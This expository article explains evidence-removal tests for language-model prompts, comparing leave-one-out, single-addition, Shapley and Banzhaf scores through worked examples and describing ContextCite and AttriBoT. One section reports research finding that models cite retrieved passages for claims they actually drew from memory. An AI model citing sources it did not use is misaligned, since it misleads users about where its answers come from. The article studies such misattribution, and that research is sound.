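# Evidence-removal tests for language models: what sparse subsets and near-complete prompts each show

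## What does an evidence-removal test measure?

An evidence-removal test is a way to find which parts of a language model's input affect its answer. A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many users put documents, such as search results, a contract or a patient's notes, into the prompt along with a question. The tester deletes some of this material, gives the shortened prompt to the same model and measures how much the answer changes. The result can help trace a wrong statement to the passage the model misread, or find a sentence an attacker planted in a web page.

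A small invented case will do for the definitions. The question is "In what year did the Harnby footbridge open?", and the prompt contains three passages:

- Passage A: "The footbridge opened two years after the town hall."
- Passage B: "The town hall opened in 1929."
- Passage C: "A guidebook gives 1931 as the year the footbridge opened."

Given all three, the model answers "1931". Harnby does not exist, so no model could have learned the date in training.

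The question and the instruction to reply with a year form the task frame, the part of the prompt that the tester never removes. The passages are the removable pieces, called factors or sources. The tester can choose documents, paragraphs or single words as factors; *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences. The complete prompt contains the task frame and every factor, while a subset prompt is the task frame with some or all factors removed. A subset prompt is sparse if few or no factors remain, and near-complete if only one or a few are missing. Three passages allow eight versions of the prompt, including the bare task frame and the complete prompt.

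For each version, the tester records one number, v(S), where S is the set of factors present and v is the value function. The rest of the analysis depends on what this number measures.

### What to record

An evidence-removal test usually measures the log-probability of the original answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The tester has the model answer the complete prompt once, then computes the log-probability of that answer under each subset prompt.

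Suppose deleting passage C lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.8 to 0.2. The log-probability drop is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. A fall from 0.004 to 0.001 would give the same drop, because the drop depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert the probability p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), before they fit a statistical model to the results. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but the logit can take any real value, which makes it a more natural target for regression. In the footbridge case the logit goes from 1.39 to −1.39, a drop of 2.77. The choice between log-probability and logit matters most when p is close to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers the log-probability by only 0.10 but the logit by 2.40. For answers that were improbable to begin with, the two drops are nearly equal.

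A tester can also have the model answer each subset prompt many times and record how often the new answers agree with the original one. This takes more computation and requires a rule for what counts as agreement.

Keeping the original answer fixed avoids both problems, but the score then doesn't show which other answers became more likely. When the probability of "1931" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its log-probability drops by 1.39, wherever the missing 0.6 has gone. The model might now answer 1929, having confused the bridge with the town hall. It might reply that the passages do not state the year, or give the same answer in other words, such as "It opened in 1931".

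Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, make the same point about training data. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the model is retrained without some source and answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content has changed, so the source counts as having contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the content is the same, so the source does not count. A score based on the probability of the original wording could count the source as contributing in both cases.

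Longer answers bring another difficulty, because the model scores each token given the preceding tokens of the original answer. If the first sentence already states 1931, the model can get the year from there when it scores the third sentence, so deleting passage C will hardly change that sentence's score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues let the user attribute a single chosen statement, but they too compute its probability given the response up to that point.

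### Three ways to score a passage

Here are invented probabilities for all eight versions of the footbridge prompt, with v as the log-probability of "1931".

| Passages present | Probability of "1931" | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| A | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| B | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| A and B | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| A and C | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| B and C | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| A, B and C | 0.80 | −0.22 |

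Call the set of all factors N and the empty set ∅. The single-addition effect of factor i is the change in v when the tester adds that factor to the task frame alone:

v({i}) − v(∅)

For passage C this is ln(0.50 / 0.05), or 2.30. The leave-one-out effect starts from the other end. It is the change in v when the tester deletes the factor from the complete prompt, with the sign set so that a helpful factor scores above zero:

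v(N) − v(N without i)

For passage C this is the 1.39 worked out above.

The Shapley value uses every subset. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who took part. Picture the passages entering the prompt one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of passage C is the average change in v at the moment when C comes in, over all possible orders. With n factors the formula is

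φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (number of subsets of the same size as S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the other factors, and the count in the denominator is also of subsets of the other factors. Each subset size therefore gets the same total weight. Passage C adds 2.30 to the bare task frame, 2.48 when A is already there, 1.79 when B is, and 1.39 when both are. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the result is 1.94.

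| Passage | Single-addition effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| C | 2.30 | 1.39 | 1.94 |

The first two columns can differ, as they do here on whether passage A matters at all. The Shapley values add up to 2.77, which is exactly the difference between the bare task frame and the complete prompt. The other columns need not add up to that difference, and here they sum to about 3.0 and 2.0.

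Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that this makes the Shapley value the most complete of the available summaries. It is the only score that always divides up the whole difference while also meeting a few other conditions, for example that a factor which never changes anything gets zero. But it takes far more computation. With 20 passages, the leave-one-out effects take 21 prompts and exact Shapley values take 1,048,576. The Shapley value is also an average in which, with 20 passages, the single-addition effect and the leave-one-out effect each get one twentieth of the weight. The other nine tenths goes to effects measured in prompts of intermediate size, which may not matter much to someone who wants to know what a passage did in the prompt the model actually received.

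### From erased words to deleted passages

Covert and colleagues connect the logic of evidence-removal tests to the method of difference of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. This method compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one, and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

In language processing, an early systematic version came from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They worked with small neural networks that labelled words or judged the sentiment of film reviews. They erased parts of what a network processed, such as whole words or single dimensions of the number lists that represent words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores came out negative, meaning that the network did better without the word. One such word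 was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review. (A test that tracks the model's own original answer would read differently here. If the network had called the review negative, "bonehead" would have counted as supporting that answer.)

Removing part of the input can have a large effect on a trained network even when the network could learn the task without it. Li and colleagues found that a single dimension of GloVe, a widely used set of word representations, dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, another dimension became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop.

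By 2020 there were dozens of such methods for images, tables and text. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 of them differ in only three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarize the results as a score per feature. For prompts, the first choice is the removal operator (such as deletion or a placeholder), and the second is the value function. The single-addition effect, the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value are options for the third. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others, so two testers who both report "the effect of removing passage C" may have run quite different experiments. Six of the methods they list delete one feature from the full input. Only one adds a single feature to an empty input, and it does so by training a separate model on each feature.

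Language models made it easy to test evidence by adding it, because they accept prompts of almost any length and don't need retraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term "context attribution" for scoring the parts of a prompt by their effect on a response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) introduced approximations to the leave-one-out effect that require less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) still uses this score, and studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all of a prompt's leave-one-out effects at once.

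*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the leave-one-out effects to sort passages. It sets negative effects to zero and gives each passage its share of the total. A passage with at least an equal share (one third, if there are three) counts as real support from the prompt. The rest count as covered mainly by what the model already knew. This rule can misclassify passages. In the footbridge example, passage C has 71% of the total and passages A and B have 15% each, so the rule would attribute A and B to prior knowledge, even though the town does not exist and the model could not have known about it. A passage can have a small share simply because removing another passage has a larger effect.

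### Causing an answer and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues introduced terms for two kinds of attribution that people confuse when they ask where an answer came from. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, while contributive attribution finds sources that led the model to produce it. Their paper applies contributive attribution only to training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended the term to prompts, comparing the model's behavior on the full prompt with the same model's behavior on a shorter one. Evidence-removal tests measure contribution, which depends on the model, whereas a passage that supports a statement would still support it if a different model had written it.

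Support and influence can each occur without the other. Suppose the model had answered "1929" because it mistook the town hall's date for the footbridge's. A search for passages that support this answer would find none. But deleting passage B would probably make "1929" much less likely, which would lead the tester to the sentence that caused the mistake.

In the opposite case, a passage supports an answer that the model took from elsewhere, usually from parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens when models answer from retrieved passages and cite them. They picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and had the model answer again. A model that repeated the original value had used its memory. Six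 small open models released in 2024 did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

Those percentages depend on the edit. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Some apparent reliance on memory may therefore be due to the false date being implausible.

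Software that judges whether a passage implies a claim could not tell which claims the models had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues say this happened because the models choose citations that agree with what they have written. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cited passages in the edited prompts no longer contained the date in the claim, and a competent checker should have detected that.

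Leave-one-out effects did only a little better. They scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at telling the two kinds of claim apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One likely reason is that a passage that agrees with the model's memory can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. Deleting the passage then lowers that probability without changing the answer.

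## Why do sparse subsets and near-complete prompts rank evidence differently?

The single-addition effect measures what changes when one factor is added to the bare task frame, while the leave-one-out effect measures what changes when one is removed from the complete prompt. If factors work together or can substitute for each other, the two effects can rank them differently.

This example uses a prompt with two passages and a score v that is 1 if the model gives the answer under study and 0 if it doesn't. In the AND case, the model needs both passages. For example, one may say that a bridge opened two years after a town hall, and the other may say when the town hall opened. Adding either passage alone to the bare task frame doesn't produce the answer, so both single-addition effects are 0. Deleting either from the complete prompt loses the answer, so both leave-one-out effects are 1. In the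 OR case, each passage states the answer, so either is enough alone. Both single-addition effects are therefore 1, and both leave-one-out effects are 0 because the other passage remains.

| Case | Single-addition effect of each passage | Leave-one-out effect of each passage | Shapley value of each passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR (either will do) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

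With only two passages, the Shapley value is the average of the other two scores, so it is 1/2 in both cases and doesn't distinguish them.

A single prompt can contain both patterns, in which case sparse subsets and near-complete prompts rank the passages in opposite orders. Suppose the question asks who built a bridge and when, and v is the number of parts answered correctly. Passages W and X each name the builder, while Y and Z give the year only in combination. The single-addition effects are 1 for W and X and 0 for Y and Z, while the leave-one-out effects are 0 for W and X and 1 for Y and Z. The ranking reverses even though the example has no noise and the model stays the same. All four passages have a Shapley value of 1/2.

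### Splitting the score into dividends

The economist John Harsanyi gave game theorists a way to keep track of such combinations in 1963. For a group of factors B, the Harsanyi dividend is

a(B) = Σ (−1)^(|B|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of B, including the empty set and B itself, and |B| is the number of factors in B. The dividend is what remains of v(B) after subtracting the dividends of all smaller groups inside B. For two factors, *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out all the terms. The empty set has the dividend v(∅), each factor has the change it makes when it enters alone, and the pair has

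a({A, B}) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅).

In the AND case, each factor's dividend is 0 and the pair's is 1. In the OR case, each factor's dividend is 1. These add up to 2, but the score with both factors is only 1, so the pair's dividend is −1. A negative dividend often means that the factors overlap.

Adding up the dividends of all the groups inside S, including the empty one, gives back v(S). Now let a tester add factor i to a prompt that already contains S. The only new groups are those made up of i and some members of S, possibly none. So

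v(S with i) − v(S) = Σ a(R with i), summed over all subsets R of S.

*What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) proves this identity in one line and builds most of its results on it. The identity also explains why sparse subsets and near-complete prompts can rank evidence differently. If S is empty, only one term remains, and the single-addition effect of i is a({i}). If S contains every other factor, all the terms remain, and the leave-one-out effect is the sum of a(C) over every group C that contains i. The two effects differ by the total of i's dividends from groups of two or more.

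Passage A of the footbridge prompt had a single-addition effect of 0 and a leave-one-out effect of 0.29. Its own dividend is 0, because an interval of two years is no use without a starting date. The pair of A and passage B, which has the date, has a dividend of 0.69. The pair of A and the guidebook in passage C has a dividend of 0.18. All three together have a dividend of −0.59, because A and B together lead to a year that the guidebook already gives. The four dividends add up to the leave-one-out effect of 0.29, allowing for rounding.

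Both averages also follow from the dividends. In a random order of entry, the dividend a(C) appears when the last member of C enters, and each member is equally likely to be last. The Shapley value therefore gives each member 1/|C| of the dividend, which *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes as an equal share for every player who helps to create it.

The Banzhaf value comes from work on voting power that the lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965. It averages a factor's effect over all subsets of the other factors, weighting each subset equally. This is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to include each of the other factors. Adding factor i contributes a(C) only if the other |C| − 1 members of C are all present, which has probability 1/2^(|C|−1).

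| Score | Part of a(C) that each member of C receives |
|---|---|
| Single-addition effect | all of it if C has one member, otherwise nothing |
| Leave-one-out effect | all of it |
| Shapley value | 1/\|C\| |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(\|C\|−1) |

Shapley and Banzhaf both give each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend. As groups grow, the Banzhaf share shrinks faster. In a group of ten, each member gets a tenth of the dividend under Shapley and 1/512 under Banzhaf.

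If every group of two or more factors has a dividend of zero, the factors' effects add up and all four scores agree. The scores can also agree when some of these dividends are nonzero, because positive and negative dividends can cancel. Suppose a model gives a date only if at least two of three passages support it. Each pair then has a dividend of +1, and the group of three has −2. Adding one passage to the task frame doesn't change the output, nor does deleting one from the complete prompt, so every passage scores 0 at both ends. Yet each passage has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. A tester who checks only the two ends could wrongly conclude that none of the passages matters.

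### From the sparse end to the complete end

The four scores are easier to compare on a single scale. Suppose the tester keeps each of the other factors with probability q, independently of the rest, and then measures the effect of adding factor i. The effect brings in a(C) whenever the other members of C have all survived, which happens with probability q^(|C|−1). The expected effect of i is therefore

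e(i, q) = Σ a(C) q^(|C|−1), summed over all groups C that contain i.

This formula, which also appears in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), comes from a construction that the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972, the multilinear extension. Owen let each factor have its own probability x_j of being present and considered the expected score

F(x) = Σ a(C) × (the product of x_j over all j in C).

F is linear in each x_i when the others are held fixed, so its slope in x_i equals the expected difference between having factor i and not having it. When all the probabilities equal q, this slope is e(i, q).

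At q = 0, only the term a({i}) remains, which is the single-addition effect. At q = 1, every dividend counts in full, which gives the leave-one-out effect. At q = 1/2, the result is the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is the average over all q from 0 to 1, because the average of q^(|C|−1) over that range is 1/|C|. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this averaging result, Owen's theorem, to compute Shapley values.

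The picture also shows why Shapley values add up to the difference in score between the task frame and the complete prompt. At any q, the effects of all the factors add up to the rate at which the expected score rises as q rises. Averaging that rate from q = 0 to q = 1 gives the total rise, v(N) − v(∅). Effects measured at a single q, such as Banzhaf values, can add up to more or less than this total.

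In the prompt with the builder and the year, the effect of W or X is 1 − q, and that of Y or Z is q. The effects are equal at q = 1/2. If a tester keeps 30% of the passages (q = 0.3), W has an effect of 0.7 and Y has an effect of 0.3. If the tester keeps 90% (q = 0.9), Y ranks higher, with an effect of 0.9 compared with 0.1 for W.

Effects can also change greatly in size without changing rank. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) studies a game in which each source independently succeeds with its own probability p_i, and one success is enough. The effect of source i is p_i times the product of (1 − p_j q) over the other sources, which shrinks as q grows. With five sources that each have p = 0.5, the single-addition effect is 0.5 and the leave-one-out effect is about 0.03, one-sixteenth as large. If the sources differ in p, the one with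 the higher p ranks higher at every q below 1, and also at q = 1 unless some source is certain to succeed. A reversal in rank requires factors that combine in different ways, as the two pairs of passages do in the bridge example.

With many factors, q has to be very close to 1 before a test resembles leave-one-out. If a tester keeps each of 20 passages independently with probability 0.9, the 19 passages other than the one being tested will all be present in only about 14% of trials.

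*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) connects the same scale to regression. Suppose we approximate v by a constant plus one number per factor, and minimize the squared error over all subsets, weighting each subset by its probability when each factor is kept with probability q. The number for factor i is then exactly e(i, q). So a linear regression on randomly shortened prompts, given enough prompts and no penalty on the coefficients, estimates the effect at the q the tester chose. That choice affects which passages rank highest.

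Marichal and Mathonet also explain the difference between the two averages by treating the probability that a factor is present as unknown. If each factor has its own probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1 independently of the others, averaging over the possibilities gives the Banzhaf value. If all factors share one unknown probability, the average is the Shapley value. A search system that returns many passages for some questions and few for others is closer to the shared-probability case, because its passages tend to go missing together.

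### A three-factor example

Let the question be "In what year did the Harnby library open?", with three new passages:

- Passage A: "The station opened in 1904."
- Passage B: "A railway history dates the opening of the station to 1904."
- Passage C: "The library opened three years before the station."

The model can work out 1901 if it has C and at least one of A and B. Let v be 1 when it answers 1901 and 0 otherwise, so v = C and (A or B).

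| Passages present | v | Dividend of this group |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | −1 |

The last dividend is −1 because the two pairs' dividends add up to 2, one more than the score. Passage A belongs to one pair with a nonzero dividend and to the group of three. Its single-addition effect is 0, and its leave-one-out effect is 1 − 1 = 0. Its Shapley value is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Passage B has the same scores. Passage C belongs to both pairs, so its leave-one-out effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, its Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and its Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

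| Passage | Single-addition effect | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Effect at keep-probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | q − q² |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | q − q² |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2q − q² |

The last column reflects when each passage matters. Passage A matters only if C is present and B is missing, which has probability q(1 − q). This probability is zero at q = 0 and q = 1, and largest at q = 1/2. Passage C matters if at least one of A and B is present.

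Both sets of measurements are correct. The three passages look equally useless in sparse subsets because no single passage gives the year. Only C seems to count in near-complete prompts, because it is the only passage whose removal stops the model from giving the year.

The footbridge prompt has roughly the opposite structure. The guidebook in passage C is enough to give the answer, and so are A and B together. Reduced to zeros and ones, that is v = C or (A and B). Its single-addition effects are 0, 0 and 1, and its leave-one-out effects are all 0, which is the library result with the two tests swapped. But the Shapley values are still 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the Banzhaf values are still 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The effect of C is now 1 − q², which is the old curve reversed, and reversing a curve changes neither its average (the Shapley value) nor its midpoint (the Banzhaf value). A Shapley value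 of 2/3 for passage C therefore doesn't show whether C is necessary for the answer.

Plotting the effect at every q would separate these two prompts, but with four or more factors, even the complete set of curves can miss differences between prompts. All four scores are semivalues, which average a factor's effect over subsets with weights that depend only on subset size. Fried shows that a factor's semivalues determine its total dividend from groups of each size and nothing more, so they can miss how that total is divided among groups of the same size. In his smallest example, adapted here to passages numbered 1 to 4, the pairs 1-2 and 3-4 have dividends of +1, the pairs 1-3 and 2-4 have −1, and everything else is 0. Every passage belongs to one positive and one negative pair, so every semivalue gives every passage zero. Yet the score is 1 for a prompt with only passages 1 and 2, and −1 for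 a prompt with only 1 and 3.

Finding such patterns requires testing groups of factors. According to Fried's count, measuring single factors and pairs at every subset size is enough to recover the whole table for four or five factors, but 20 factors would require measuring groups of up to ten.

### Effects of pairs

Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) uses this idea for groups of any size: the interaction of a group is the interaction of its other members when factor j is present, minus their interaction when j is absent. For factors i and j, with the set S already in the prompt, the interaction is

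v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

A positive result means the pair's joint effect is greater than the sum of the two separate effects, and a negative result means it is smaller. Marichal and Mathonet trace the measure to Owen, who averaged it over the possible sets S.

As with single factors, the result depends on S. If S is empty, it is the pair's own dividend, a({i, j}). If S contains all the other factors, it is the sum of a(C) over every group C that contains both i and j. If each other factor is kept with probability q, the expected interaction is the sum of a(C) q^(|C|−2) over the same groups. Averaging over q gives the Shapley interaction index, in which each group C contributes a(C)/(|C| − 1).

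Here are the results for the library prompt:

| Pair | From the empty end | Shapley interaction index | From the full end | Interaction at keep-probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | +1 | +1/2 | 0 | 1 − q |
| A with B | 0 | −1/2 | −1 | −q |

When added to an empty prompt, passages A and C do nothing separately but give the answer together, so they form a perfect AND pair. In the complete prompt, B is also present and A has no effect whether or not C is there, so A and C no longer interact. A and B, by contrast, interact only when C is present. Without C, they do nothing alone or together, but once C is there either one is enough to give the answer, which makes them an OR pair.

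An interaction measured from the complete prompt is a full-context effect. For a pair i and j, it is v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both). For a single factor, it is the ordinary leave-one-out effect. (Some authors define these quantities in terms of deletions, which reverses the sign for single factors and other groups of odd size.) Marichal and Mathonet distinguish such interactions from the total effect of a pair. Deleting both A and B from the library prompt lowers the score by 1, because C alone can't give the year. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the score. The full-context interaction is −1, and the total effect is the sum of the two separate effects minus this interaction: 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1.

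In the library prompt, the interactions weaken or strengthen along the scale without changing sign. The sign does change in Marichal and Mathonet's example of a majority vote among three players, which works like the date that needs support from two of three passages. If the third passage is missing, the model needs both of the others, and their interaction is +1. If the third passage is present, the model needs only one of them, and their interaction is −1. If each passage is kept with probability q, the average interaction is 1 − 2q. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are both 0, although the two passages interact strongly whether or not the third is present.

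The sign can change because the dividends of larger groups contribute more as q rises, and their sum can outweigh the pair's own dividend. Whether two passages are complementary or redundant therefore depends on what else is in the prompt.

It also requires saying what v measures. In the footbridge prompt, adding B alone raises the probability of "1931" from 0.05 to 0.10, and adding B when C is already present raises it from 0.50 to 0.60. In plain probability, B adds more with C present (0.10 against 0.05), so the interaction from the empty end is +0.05 and B and C are complementary. In log-probability, B adds less with C present, because a rise by a fifth is smaller than a doubling, so the interaction is −0.51 and B and C are redundant.

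### The same table from either end

Although the scores disagree, no anchor loses information if the tester reports the effects of groups of every size. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens) shows that the dividends, the full-context effects (up to a change of sign) and the complete sets of Shapley and Banzhaf interactions all describe the same table of scores, so each can be converted into any of the others.

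The library prompt illustrates this. If we count up from the task frame, the score starts at 0. It gains 1 if A and C are both present, gains 1 if B and C are both present, and loses 1 if all three are present. If we count down from the complete prompt, the score starts at 1. It loses 1 if C is missing, loses 1 if A and B are both missing, and gains 1 if all three are missing. Both descriptions reproduce all eight rows, just as Taylor expansions of a polynomial around two different points have different slopes but give the same polynomial.

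The upward and downward lists can predict different scores once testers shorten them, as they nearly always do with more than a handful of factors. With only the single-factor terms of the library prompt kept, the upward list predicts a score of 0 for every prompt, which is right for five of the eight. The downward list predicts a 1 whenever C is present, which is right for seven. For the mirror-image prompt, C or (A and B), the upward list is right for seven and the downward list for five.

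Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They split a model's log-odds for the next word into an AND part, which they expand in terms of the words present, and an OR part, which they expand in terms of the words removed. They choose the split that makes the list of interactions short. In one of their examples, the words "fly" and "airspace" form an OR interaction with an effect of −0.53 on the word "rules". On this account, either word lowers the log-odds by 0.53, and adding the other lowers them no further. Using only the words present, the same effect would take three terms, with −0.53 for each word and +0.53 for the pair. Both descriptions fit the measurements, so the label "OR" depends partly on a preference for short descriptions.

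### Choosing between the views

Marichal and Mathonet write that no power or interaction index suits every practical situation, and that the choice often depends on the problem. For prompts, it also matters which other evidence is present. Someone who wants to know whether the model would still have given its answer without passage A needs to test the complete prompt minus A. A developer whose search tool often returns a single passage may care more about what each passage does alone. A publisher dividing a fixed payment among several sources needs shares that add up to the total. That is a reason to use Shapley values, although they can hide whether a source was indispensable.

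The choice can matter outside constructed examples too. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 256 subset prompts to compute interactions from the empty end, from the full end and as Shapley averages. The resulting rankings of the audited decisions correlated at 0.77 between the empty end and the Shapley average, but at only 0.32 between the two ends.

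Even with the question settled, the score for one factor may not show the combined effect of several. An editor shortening the library prompt might see leave-one-out effects of zero for A and B and delete both. But each zero was measured with the other passage still in place, and deleting both removes the year the station opened.

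## Which subsets do context-attribution methods test?

A prompt with 98 sentences has about 3 × 10^29 subset prompts, and a practical method runs the model on a few dozen or a few hundred of them. Some methods test near-complete prompts, some test sparse subsets, and others mostly test subsets of intermediate size. Most methods report one number per sentence, and readers can't tell from that number alone which kind of subset was tested.

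### Random halves

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, draws its prompts at random from all possible subsets:

1. Toss a fair coin for every sentence in the context, and delete the sentences that come up tails.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and compute the probability of the original answer, on the logit scale.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit as a constant plus one weight for each sentence present. These weights are the attribution scores.

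The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 measurements could not determine 98 weights. The number of prompts LASSO needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter, so adding irrelevant sentences requires few additional prompts.

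This works only if few sentences matter. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted those whose deletion changed the probability by at least a factor of two. The counts were usually small for both news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. But they may be too low, because this test would miss a sentence that repeats another one still in the prompt.

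One ContextCite example is a question about the weather in Antarctica, with 98 sentences of context and 32 random prompts. Each prompt keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so it keeps 49 sentences on average, with a standard deviation of √98/2, or about 5. Around 97% of such prompts keep between 39 and 59 sentences. The bare task frame and the complete prompt are each about ten standard deviations from the average, and the chance that a random prompt keeps at least 93 of the 98 sentences is about 2 × 10^−22. ContextCite therefore never tests the complete prompt with one sentence missing, or one sentence alone. It extrapolates to both cases from prompts that keep about half the sentences.

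In the Antarctica example, the extrapolation may well be safe. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects. Effects that add up this way are the same in every region. The scores have also been useful for choosing sparse prompts. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked the question again, its answers improved on average on two question-answering datasets.

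### What the weights estimate

Marichal and Mathonet's regression result shows that an unpenalized linear fit to enough fair-coin prompts gives each sentence a weight equal to its Banzhaf value, even when the sentences' effects don't add up. Each sentence has its own coin, so the prompts that contain sentence i and those that lack it have the same mixture of other sentences. The weight of i is therefore the difference between the two groups' average logits. ContextCite's scores only estimate Banzhaf values, because LASSO shrinks the weights toward zero and a sample of 32 prompts adds noise.

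Liu and colleagues, who developed the AttriBoT shortcuts for leave-one-out effects, describe ContextCite differently, as a linear model trained to approximate leave-one-out scores. The footbridge prompt allows a check. These are its scores on the logit scale, with all eight subsets in the fit and no penalty:

| Passage | Single-addition effect | Weight from uniform subsets | Leave-one-out effect |
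|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| C | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.77 |

Passages A and B have the same leave-one-out effect, but the uniform fit gives B about 1.7 times the weight of A. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. With five sentences and v again equal to 1 or 0, every leave-one-out effect is 1 in an AND case, where the answer requires all five sentences, and 0 in an OR case, where each sentence states the answer. The uniform fit gives every sentence a weight of 1/16 in both cases. The description therefore holds when effects add up, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

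Liu and colleagues leave the probability of keeping each sentence, p, unspecified. As p approaches 1, the fitted weights approach leave-one-out effects. But with p = 0.99 and 98 sentences, about 37% of the random prompts would be complete, and about 72% of the sentences would appear in all 32 prompts. Setting p = 0.5 makes each prompt informative about every sentence, but the weights then measure effects in prompts that keep about half the sentences.

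Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest testing its predictions on a few more random prompts. That test can miss the failure in the example with five copies of the answer, because it mostly uses prompts like those used to fit the model. For a prompt with none of the five copies, the linear model predicts a score of 0.81, while the true score is 0. Only one random prompt in 32 lacks all five, so a set of 32 test prompts has a 36% chance of including none of them.

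### Deletions from the complete prompt

Computing exact leave-one-out effects for 98 sentences requires 98 additional prompts, nearly all of them close to full length. AttriBoT reduces this computation in four ways.

The first way to reduce computation is to store and reuse the intermediate results for everything before a deleted sentence. Deleting the sentence doesn't change those results, because language models process text from left to right. In theory this reuse halves the computation. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times, with no change in the scores beyond rounding errors.

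Another shortcut is to delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only within the paragraphs that had the largest effects. This relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97. Individual paragraphs can still be exceptions. If a paragraph states the answer in two sentences, deleting either one alone can have no effect, while deleting the whole paragraph removes the answer.

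AttriBoT can also have the large model write the answer and a smaller model from the same family compute how much each deletion lowers that answer's probability. The correlation with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. Finally, the small model can discard most of the sentences so that the large model tests only the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked sentences included 85% of those with unusually large effects in the large model.

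Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. But the two shortcuts that discard text also change the experiment. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the program keeps two of ten paragraphs and joins them into a shorter context before it tests any sentences, so every sentence score comes from a prompt that lacks the other eight.

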